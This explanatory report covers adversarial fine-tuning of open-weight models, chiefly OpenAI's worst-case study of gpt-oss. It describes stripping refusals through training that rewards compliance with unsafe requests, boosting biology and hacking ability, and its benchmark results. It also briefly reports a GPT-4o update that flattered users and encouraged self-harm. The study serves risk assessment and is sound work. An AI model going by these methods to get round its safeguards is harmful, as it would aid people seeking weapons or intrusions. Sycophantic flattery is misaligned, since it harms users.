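# Adversarial Fine-Tuning Tests and Capability Threshold Decisions for Open-Weight AI Models

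## What does a developer decide when it publishes a model's weights?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Examples include DeepSeek's R1 and the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Before publishing, a developer has to judge whether someone could use the model, either as released or after further training, to cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. One way to find out is adversarial fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a private copy of the model as an attacker might.

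A language model's weights are a long list of numbers that determine what text the model produces from a given input. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). They fit in a file of about 65 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Training sets the numbers in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and acquires most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model uses that knowledge, including how it reasons, when it calls on tools such as a web browser, and, through refusal training, which requests it turns down.

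Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. It takes far less computing than building a model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, and someone who fine-tunes it starts from the finished result. Most fine-tuning is harmless, and the freedom to do it is a large part of why people want open weights. But refusal training changes the same numbers that hold everything else the model has learned, so more training can reverse it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

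### Hosted and open release

The usual alternative to publishing the weights is to offer the model as a hosted service. Users send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers, and the weights never leave the developer's control. The developer can use filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and can monitor for patterns of misuse across many conversations. It can also check customers' identities, ban accounts, and change or withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

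A recent test gives an idea of how much these outer layers can matter. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks from new technology, examined OpenAI's hosted model GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several variants of the same underlying model: some with full production safeguards, one with the biological filters switched off, and one with neither filters nor refusal behaviour. Every variant with production safeguards refused all of a set of requests about evading screening. An early variant without the filters rarely refused, which exposed a weakness in the model itself that the filters had hidden. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the set.

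If OpenAI had published the weights of that early variant, users would have had the model without the filters, and a corrected version would have reached only those who chose to download it. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable, but anyone who runs the model can trivially turn them off. The developer also can't see what people do with the model on their own machines, and it has no accounts to ban.

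A developer also can't withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would still work.

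Developers still have reasons to publish weights. Open weights let outside researchers study a model directly, and they spread control over the technology among more people. OpenAI's model card also mentions health care in poorer settings, where privacy and cost can rule out a hosted service. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. An ability that worries the developers of hosted models is therefore likely to appear soon in a model that anyone can download.

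### Capability thresholds and who applies them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance in a developer's own safety framework, at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards or a halt. The most relevant example here is the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

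In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Each part of that definition affects the result:

- A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Help that only an experienced virologist could use does not count towards this threshold.
- Known threats are ones that already exist. Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one belongs under Critical.
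- "Counterfactual" means that the help has to go beyond what the person could have managed without the model. OpenAI fixes the comparison at unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

This kind of help is generally called uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something compared with the other means available. If 2 in 100 novices could complete a laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 10 in 100 could when they also had the model, the uplift would be eight percentage points. OpenAI has not set a number for "meaningful" uplift, so applying its definition takes a good deal of judgement. Because the 2021 baseline predates today's chatbots, a model can be High even if several existing models already offer the same help.

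A determination is the developer's formal judgement of whether a model has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, it begins with automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or an outside assessment. It also considers how sound the tests were, so a score alone does not decide the outcome. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside experts may advise, but OpenAI, which wants to release the model, makes the decision.

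Developers often have to judge a model's capability level before the evidence is complete. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. By September 1 it had run more tests, and in *Path to Astra* it designated the model Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Between the two announcements, OpenAI promised changes to its Preparedness Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), so the definition of High given above is best read as the one in force when OpenAI judged gpt-oss.

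A developer can often release a hosted model even after determining that its capability is High. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology and released it with safeguards in July 2025. The framework describes three kinds of argument that such safeguards are good enough against malicious users: the model refuses and withstands attempts to bypass its refusals, monitoring catches misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. If the weights are openly published, further training undermines the first argument, and the other two fail because the developer can't monitor use or restrict access. The release decision therefore depends much more on whether the model really is below the threshold.

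### Why the released version is the wrong one to test

Testing the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI intended to publish gave a badly misleading result on at least one important test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) used a set of long-form questions that OpenAI had built with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. The questions cover five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to its release, and an automated grader marks the answers against detailed rubrics. Human experts score roughly 20%, but the version of gpt-oss intended for publication scored 0.0.

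The model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score doesn't show whether it could have answered correctly. The researchers then trained a copy to comply and to do well at biology, and it beat the experts.

Refusals did not distort every test this much. Most of OpenAI's biology questions are harmless in themselves, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and the released model seldom refused them. But its scores can still understate the danger, because an attacker can not only remove refusals but also train the model to be better at the dangerous task or connect it to tools that supply what it lacks.

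According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of open models before gpt-oss estimated possible harms by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a reasonable measure of how a model will treat ordinary users, but they are of little use for predicting what someone could do by retraining it. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

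OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss keeps apart three questions that are easy to run together:

1. What can the model do as released?
2. What could it do after hostile training?
3. What would it add to the models that people can already download?

OpenAI answered that the released model scored below the company's indicative scores for High, that the hostile copies also stayed below High in biology and cybersecurity, and that existing open models came close to the hostile copy on most of the biology tests. These answers all supported release, but for another model they could conflict, because a model can look harmless as released and become dangerous after a little training. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured the difference in dangerous capability between safeguarded and modified versions of two families of open models, and found that it grew with model size.

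Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) made the term prominent in this debate, comparing open models with closed models and with older technology such as web search. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever else is available. The two can differ. A model might be a clear advance on every other open model and still be far too weak to help anyone build a weapon. Another might be dangerous but add almost no risk because an equally dangerous model is already online.

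Any estimate of marginal risk also depends on the baseline the developer chooses. Most capable models add some risk compared with a search engine, but few add much compared with the best open model of the same month. Closed models are harder to compare against because an attacker can use one only until its provider notices. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still fail to measure models systematically against such baselines.

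### Elicitation and repeated attempts

To learn what malicious users could do with a model, testers have to draw out the most it is capable of. This is called elicitation, and it can involve training, tools, careful prompting or repeated attempts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that developers' frameworks commonly include a commitment to test in a way that does not underestimate the model. OpenAI's rules call for the highest-capability settings, the best supporting software available, and a version of the model that almost never refuses, usually called a helpful-only model. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the rules also include fine-tuning in the test.

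OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers who fail to get a model to perform a dangerous task can't conclude that it is incapable, because they may have missed a method that someone else will find later. With a hosted model, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and tighten the safeguards if the results change. Once it publishes the weights, it can still repeat the tests, but it has no safeguards left to tighten.

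Repeated attempts are the simplest form of elicitation, and the one with a standard measure. Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a task at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 tries, and about a 92% chance in 50. A test that allows one attempt can therefore make a model look much weaker than it would be for someone who keeps trying.

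Real attempts are rarely independent because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on a problem, so the formula exaggerates the benefit of retrying. Wallace and colleagues account for this by replacing k with k^α, where α reflects how similar the attempts are. An α of 1 means the attempts are independent, while an α of 0.5 means a hundred attempts help only as much as ten independent ones.

How much pass@k reveals about danger also depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone searching downloaded software for security flaws can fail hundreds of times in private, but an intruder on a live network risks discovery with each try. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, which helps an attacker only if they can tell which one. In a hacking exercise this is usually obvious, because the program either breaks or it doesn't, but a novice with fifty versions of a laboratory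 protocol may be unable to tell which one works.

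## How did OpenAI estimate what an attacker could make of gpt-oss?

To estimate what an attacker could make of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained two private copies of the larger model before OpenAI published it, making one as capable as possible in biology and the other as capable as possible in cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning (MFT), a form of adversarial fine-tuning. They then compared both copies with other AI models and, in biology, with human experts. OpenAI put their paper online on August 5, 2025, and it later appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

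The researchers wanted to know how gpt-oss compared with existing models, and how much its scores could rise with better elicitation once outsiders had the weights. They described the training only in general terms to avoid helping real attackers, and they did not release the fine-tuned copies.

### The assumed attacker

The result of such a test depends on how much skill and money the imagined attacker has. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This attacker could train gpt-oss a good deal further but could not build a model of the same quality from scratch.

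That budget is large compared with the cost of training the original model. OpenAI spent 2.1 million processor-hours training gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 per hour. So the price of one training run is probably a smaller obstacle to the attacker building their own model than the need for expertise, data and many trial runs before a successful one.

An attacker like this is far more capable than the novice in OpenAI's definition of High, but could fine-tune the model and post it online for novices to download, as people already do with versions of open models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Harmless training, for instance in general science or cybersecurity, could also unintentionally give the model dangerous abilities.

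OpenAI gave its simulated attacker one advantage that few real attackers would have: the training software it uses for its own reasoning models.

### Removing refusals and adding ability

The attacker's simplest move is to stop the model refusing. Wallace and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Their grader rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The resulting helpful-only model refused nearly 0% of these requests and kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers also tested this model separately.

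They also trained the model to be better at the dangerous work, separately for each domain:

- In biology, the model practised answering questions while searching the web, because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing raises biology scores substantially. The practice questions came from public and in-house collections. OpenAI also made some specially, after early experiments showed that the model fell furthest short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.
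- In cybersecurity, the model practised hacking exercises on an isolated computer with standard security tools and a browser.

The researchers did not expect dramatic gains because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss with extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. They expected more training to improve particular skills but do little for general ability.

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, the third area in its Preparedness Framework, and did no special training for it. A model is High in self-improvement if it is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI thought gpt-oss was not close to that level, and that a little more training was unlikely to change that, because the model's original training already included many software and research tasks.

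OpenAI did run the ordinary and helpful-only versions on existing tests in this area. One test asked models to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI reports that the gpt-oss models scored only two percentage points below o4-mini, one of its hosted models. OpenAI still based its decision to skip the training on a prediction. The cybersecurity results later gave that prediction some support, since cybersecurity tasks depend on similar skills.

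### The biology tests

Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on four biology tests, each with a score from human experts for comparison:

- **ProtocolQA** consists of 108 short-answer questions about common published laboratory procedures. Each question introduces a serious error into a procedure and describes what went wrong as a result, and the model has to say how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience took the same test, and the expert baseline is 54%.
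- **Gryphon Free Response** is the set of long-form questions on the stages of making a biological threat on which the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero. The expert baseline is about 20%.
- **Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting** is a multiple-choice test of things that people usually learn by working in a field, such as why a procedure tends to fail in practice. The expert baseline is 80%.
- **TroubleshootingBench** was new. Experts wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that are not available online, with three questions about each. Twelve experts with PhDs then answered one question per procedure, 52 in all, and the baseline is 36.4%.

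These baselines measure expert performance in different ways. The 36.4% is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, roughly the third best of twelve. The 80% on tacit knowledge is a consensus score, which takes the most common answer to each question as the group's answer. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scores only 63% on that test. For ProtocolQA, Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% as an 80th-percentile score, while OpenAI calls it a consensus score in the model card and gives 42% for the median expert.

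The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. The fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss scored 75.7% on tacit knowledge, which beat a very good individual expert but not the experts' collective answer.

Most of the questions are harmless and test the relevant skills indirectly. To stop models from looking up the answers, the researchers blocked websites likely to contain them, such as a large public collection of laboratory procedures.

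### How the tuned model did in biology

The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test | Experts | gpt-oss before tuning | gpt-oss tuned | o3 | R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
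|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20 | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

The tuned model answered written questions about biological threats very well but was much weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. It scored more than three times the expert baseline on the Gryphon questions but barely half the expert baseline on ProtocolQA, even though OpenAI had made training material for troubleshooting experiments.

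It came out level with o3 on the two tests of written knowledge and clearly behind on the two troubleshooting tests, by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench. (Wallace and colleagues write that the tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, but the scores in their own chart put it about one point behind. The difference is too small to matter.)

The researchers also tested the versions in between, which makes it possible to see how much each change contributed:

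| Version of gpt-oss | Gryphon | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Browser added | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology training added | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |

Most of the improvement came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. Removing refusals accounted for 62.5 of the 71.5 points on the Gryphon questions, and the browser accounted for nearly all of the gain on tacit knowledge. The specialist biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points, depending on the test.

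The whole effort raised scores on the two troubleshooting tests by less than three points. Gains that small may be partly noise, since one ProtocolQA question is worth almost a point.

The researchers also asked the model each question many times and took its most common answer. This did not raise its score on tacit knowledge, which suggests that it got those questions wrong because it did not know the answers and could not find them, rather than because of occasional slips.

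The tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, but its lead was small on most tests. Kimi K2 was about as good on tacit knowledge, R1-0528 was only slightly worse on ProtocolQA, and Wallace and colleagues consider the differences on the Gryphon questions to be within the noise. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss beat all three other models by a statistically significant margin, both before and after tuning.

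These comparisons favour gpt-oss. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models or give them a browser, and used only specially worded prompts to get past their refusals. With the same treatment, those models would probably have scored higher. That supports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, but it also means the table understates what an attacker could have done with the other models.

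### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio ran a separate assessment that included four sets of questions, covering work with particular human pathogens, common molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. Wallace and colleagues report that, on average, the tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing. They used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool apparently built on DeepSeek's model, to stand in for R1 with browsing.

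The tuned model does not seem to have led on every test. On virology troubleshooting, it appears to have scored about 36%, against about 45% for R1 with browsing and about 42% for the version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed. If those figures are right, the lead of 3 to 5 points applies only to the other three tests, and the extra training made the model worse at one of the skills OpenAI was most concerned about.

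SecureBio also set longer biological design tasks, tested the model as an agent that carries out several steps on its own, and had people manually prompt it to try to get harmful help. According to OpenAI, the tuned gpt-oss generally did better on these tests than an untuned R1-0528, but it was less reliable and gave shallower answers than o3. So o3 had a clearer advantage here than on the question sets.

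The best available open models changed during the few weeks it took to complete the tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include in its comparison. OpenAI compared them with the tuned gpt-oss itself and found both competitive.

### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the participant must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or defeat a cipher to find hidden text called the flag. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on high-school and university-level challenges and some with no difficulty rating. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, so that the model could not score well just by remembering what it had practised. They used another public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training.

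Solutions to many of these challenges are online, so a model with a browser could look them up. The researchers used o3 to find sites with solutions, then blocked those sites and any page containing the correct flag. They saw no cases of the model using the browser to cheat.

After the training, scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. The tuned model still scored below o3, though by only three percentage points, according to OpenAI. These are pass@12 scores, which allow 12 attempts at each challenge.

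A harder test used five simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, where the model had to chain several steps to reach a goal, for instance by moving from one machine to another with stolen credentials. OpenAI rated four of them easy and one medium. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models succeeded when given a rough plan of attack, but OpenAI reports in its model card that none did.

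The tests had no human baseline, but the researchers expected that a cybersecurity professional could solve all of the networks and most of the challenges. They reasoned that a good score would not prove that a model was High, but a poor score would be a strong sign that it lacked skills needed to carry out attacks by itself. A score of zero on four easy networks is about as clear a sign as these tests could give, at least for the methods they tried. However, this result describes models from mid-2025, and thirteen months later OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

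The researchers tried several other ways to raise the scores. They trained the model to imitate successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, and they had it propose several next steps at each point and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

The researchers also estimated how much repeated attempts alone could improve the model's results. They fitted a curve to its results on the professional challenges, using the pass@k formula with its correction for similar attempts, and calculated that it would take 367 attempts to reach 75%. They call this estimate naive, and it extrapolates far beyond the 16 attempts per challenge that OpenAI normally runs. The estimate also depends on the model being able to solve every challenge eventually, because the formula approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.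 If the model can't solve some of the challenges at all, even 367 attempts might not be enough.

Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker working in private might manage that many attempts, but that the number would probably deter an intruder on a live network.

### Why biology improved and cybersecurity hardly did

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, neither of which helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a request in the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model did not try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and it found information that helped it make progress in only 4%.

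Most of the failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks and had little to do with knowledge of computer security. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, dropped promising approaches too early, or gave up and guessed the flag. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to overcome these weaknesses, so a few hundred more hacking exercises were unlikely to fix them.

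The evidence for this explanation is better in biology, where the researchers tested the model after each change and could see how much it helped. In cybersecurity, they inferred the cause from the kinds of mistakes the model made. But the explanation is plausible, and it fits their definition of the attacker. If the main obstacle is general ability at long tasks, an attacker would need a better model overall, which the researchers assume the attacker cannot build.

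The same explanation implies that the cybersecurity result does not carry over to later models. A developer that makes its next open model better at long tasks in general may remove the obstacle before any attacker gets involved. The biology result depends less on skill at long tasks, because an attacker can easily add a browser and a willingness to answer to almost any open model.

### From scores to a determination

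OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, rather than the study itself, decided whether gpt-oss was High. The group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after thorough fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training software.

For biology, OpenAI points out that the model did not reach the company's indicative thresholds on complex troubleshooting. It adds that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use in laboratory work that depends on seeing what is happening. The strong results on written questions did not outweigh these limitations. A novice with a good written answer may still be unable to make the procedure work, and needs help most when something goes wrong.

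This gave ProtocolQA a great deal of weight. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, noted that o3 was close to High and had already beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell how far below them the tuned model was.

Outsiders can see the comparison with o3, which served two purposes. First, OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model no more capable than o3 should be below High as well. Second, in biology, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent the most an attacker could get from the hosted model, either by tricking it into answering or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. In cybersecurity, they used the ordinary version because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

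In cybersecurity, the comparison left a wide margin, because OpenAI considered its best released models to be well below High. The margin was much thinner in biology, where OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High. OpenAI's judgement therefore put the High threshold somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent. The published biology comparisons show that the tuned gpt-oss was roughly level with o3 or below it. They do not include ChatGPT Agent, so they do not show how far the tuned gpt-oss was from that model.

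The comparison also depends on whether the earlier judgement about o3 was correct. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly guessed that there was perhaps a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High in this area, and about a 35% chance that o3 would. If o3 was High, a slightly lower score would not show that gpt-oss was safe to release.

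This problem affects the troubleshooting results less, because there the tuned model scored well below both human experts and o3. On written knowledge, it matched o3 and scored far above the experts on one of the two tests, so those scores do little to support the determination.

OpenAI's leadership went ahead with the release. In the August 2025 version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results had contributed to that decision. In the abstract for the 2026 conference, they instead say the results led them to believe that the release would cause only limited new harm.

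## How far can such an estimate fall short of the real worst case?

OpenAI used fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss to estimate the most an attacker could achieve, but a fine-tuning test, like any other form of elicitation, gives only a lower bound on that maximum.

Because such an estimate can fall short of the real worst case, a high score is much stronger evidence than a low one. Suppose the threshold is 50%. A tuned copy that scores 60% has crossed it, whatever anyone tries later. A copy that scores 28% shows that the model is below the threshold only if no other method would raise the score by another 22 points, and the developer has to judge that from how hard its testers tried. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that its hacking scores "likely represent lower bounds". Its Safety Advisory Group still had to treat them as close to an upper bound, because the release decision depended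 on what attackers could not do.

That can be reasonable if the testers are better equipped than any likely attacker, and OpenAI's were very well equipped. But Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have missed the model's full ability, and other work on open models gives some idea of how much such gaps can matter.

### What the testers left out

Training data for dangerous skills is hard to collect because experts have to prepare it. Wallace and colleagues describe their collection as fairly small and incomplete. In cybersecurity, they had plenty of cipher-breaking exercises but no examples of real zero-days, flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about. The hacking scores are therefore weaker evidence of a model's ability to find new flaws than of its ability to solve puzzles.

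The researchers also gave the model fairly simple tools. Earlier studies had got better results with more elaborate software around a model, and Wallace and colleagues think this might have helped gpt-oss too. One outside recommendation, marked as urgent, was to have the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best one. OpenAI had done this in part of its testing and declined to do it in the rest, expecting little gain.

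Attackers may not need much money to improve on a developer's setup. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, spent eight processor-hours, which would cost $16 at $2 an hour, improving a hacking agent built on an open-weight model. The agent's success rate on a set of high-school hacking exercises rose by more than 40% in relative terms, comparable to going from 50% to 70%. The set had only 36 exercises, and the model was older and smaller than gpt-oss, so it probably had more room to improve. OpenAI's extra methods added no more than four points to gpt-oss on much harder challenges.

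*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) also reports a result for gpt-oss itself, in a harmless field. Without further training, the published weights of gpt-oss-120b reached a gold-medal score on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The model wrote up to 5,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, and a selection system chose which to submit within the contest's limit of 50 per problem. It scored 446.75 out of 600. Choosing at random from the same candidates scored 300.10, so better selection alone added almost 150 points.

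Programming suits this approach because a computer can run all the candidates and compare what they do. In biology, OpenAI tried a simpler version, taking the model's most common answer, but this did not raise its score on tacit knowledge. The olympiad result therefore casts more doubt on the cybersecurity estimate than on the biology one. Even in cybersecurity, selection can help only if at least one candidate works, and gpt-oss never got into any of OpenAI's simulated networks.

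Testers can also weaken a model by accident when they remove its refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues compared two ways of removing refusals and found that fine-tuning could make a model's answers worse, while the other method did not. OpenAI used a form of fine-tuning on gpt-oss. The resulting model kept its scores on general science questions but scored four points lower on ProtocolQA, the test of finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures, though a drop that small could easily be chance.

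At greater expense, an attacker could try to restore missing knowledge through further pretraining. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the share of several other biology collections. Wallace and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could put this material back, although they note that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

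The researchers have indirect evidence that the gain would be small. OpenAI had not cut back biology data in the same way for o4-mini, one of its hosted models, yet o4-mini and gpt-oss had similar biology scores once the researchers had removed the refusals from both. If the missing material mattered a lot, o4-mini should have scored higher. But the two models may differ in other ways, and the comparison is more informative about the collections that OpenAI halved than about the hazardous documents it removed entirely.

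The browser may also have made up for some of the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answers. They don't know of anyone who has tested how far this works on complicated real tasks.

The tests add another uncertainty, because most of them are harmless stand-ins for the steps that the researchers think hold attackers back. If a real attacker would get stuck somewhere else, a low score is less reassuring than it looks. A high score may overstate the danger if the test leaves out something difficult, such as keeping cells alive.

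### How much of a score is chance

Even a model that testers had elicited perfectly would get a somewhat different score on a different set of similar questions. If it answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the usual estimate of the uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. TroubleshootingBench, the test OpenAI built from unpublished laboratory procedures, has 52 questions. For a model that gets half of them right, the calculation is

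1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 52) ≈ 0.136

or about 14 percentage points either way. A score of 50% is therefore compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how secure OpenAI's main biology results are:

| Test | Questions | gpt-oss tuned | Approximate 95% interval | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 | 25.7% | 14% to 38% | 36.4% |
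| ProtocolQA | 108 | 28.2% | 20% to 37% | 54% |

On ProtocolQA, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between the model and the experts. On TroubleshootingBench, the top of the interval is slightly above the expert baseline, so this test alone does not quite rule out chance. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only twelve experts.

These intervals may be somewhat too wide. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs, which reduces chance variation. Comparisons between two models are also more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because both models face the same easy and hard questions. This may explain how Wallace and colleagues found a statistically significant lead over other open models on TroubleshootingBench from gaps of only 7 to 9 points.

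The standard formula for confidence intervals tends to understate uncertainty on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests whose true values they knew. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They found similar problems with bootstrapping, the resampling method that Wallace and colleagues used for their biology results.

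The formula fails completely when a model scores zero, because it gives an interval of zero width. OpenAI reports 30 trials for each of its network tests, and 30 failures can't establish that a task is impossible. A model that succeeded in 9.5% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 30, and with 12 attempts it would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate for gpt-oss was probably much lower, since it failed on all five networks.

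Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many questions. OpenAI had 156 questions for TroubleshootingBench but scored models only on the 52 that the experts had answered. Using all 156 would have narrowed the interval to about 8 points at best. It would probably have stayed wider than that, because a model that understands a procedure is likely to do well on all three questions about it.

Asking more questions, however, would not reduce under-elicitation. Chance can move a score in either direction, but poor elicitation generally makes the model look weaker than it is.

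### METR's review

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to look for weaknesses in its method. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for the text of its account of the review, which it published in October 2025. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential.

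The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI would consider recommendations only if they concerned elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That was enough time to fix a test or add some training data, but not for some of the work most likely to change the estimate, such as a long laboratory trial. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or advise on whether to release it.

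METR also began with limited evidence. It saw a draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, because OpenAI was trying the method on that model first. The reviewers then questioned the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour. METR read the published gpt-oss results afterwards.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The urgent ones led to some substantial changes:

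- An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again.
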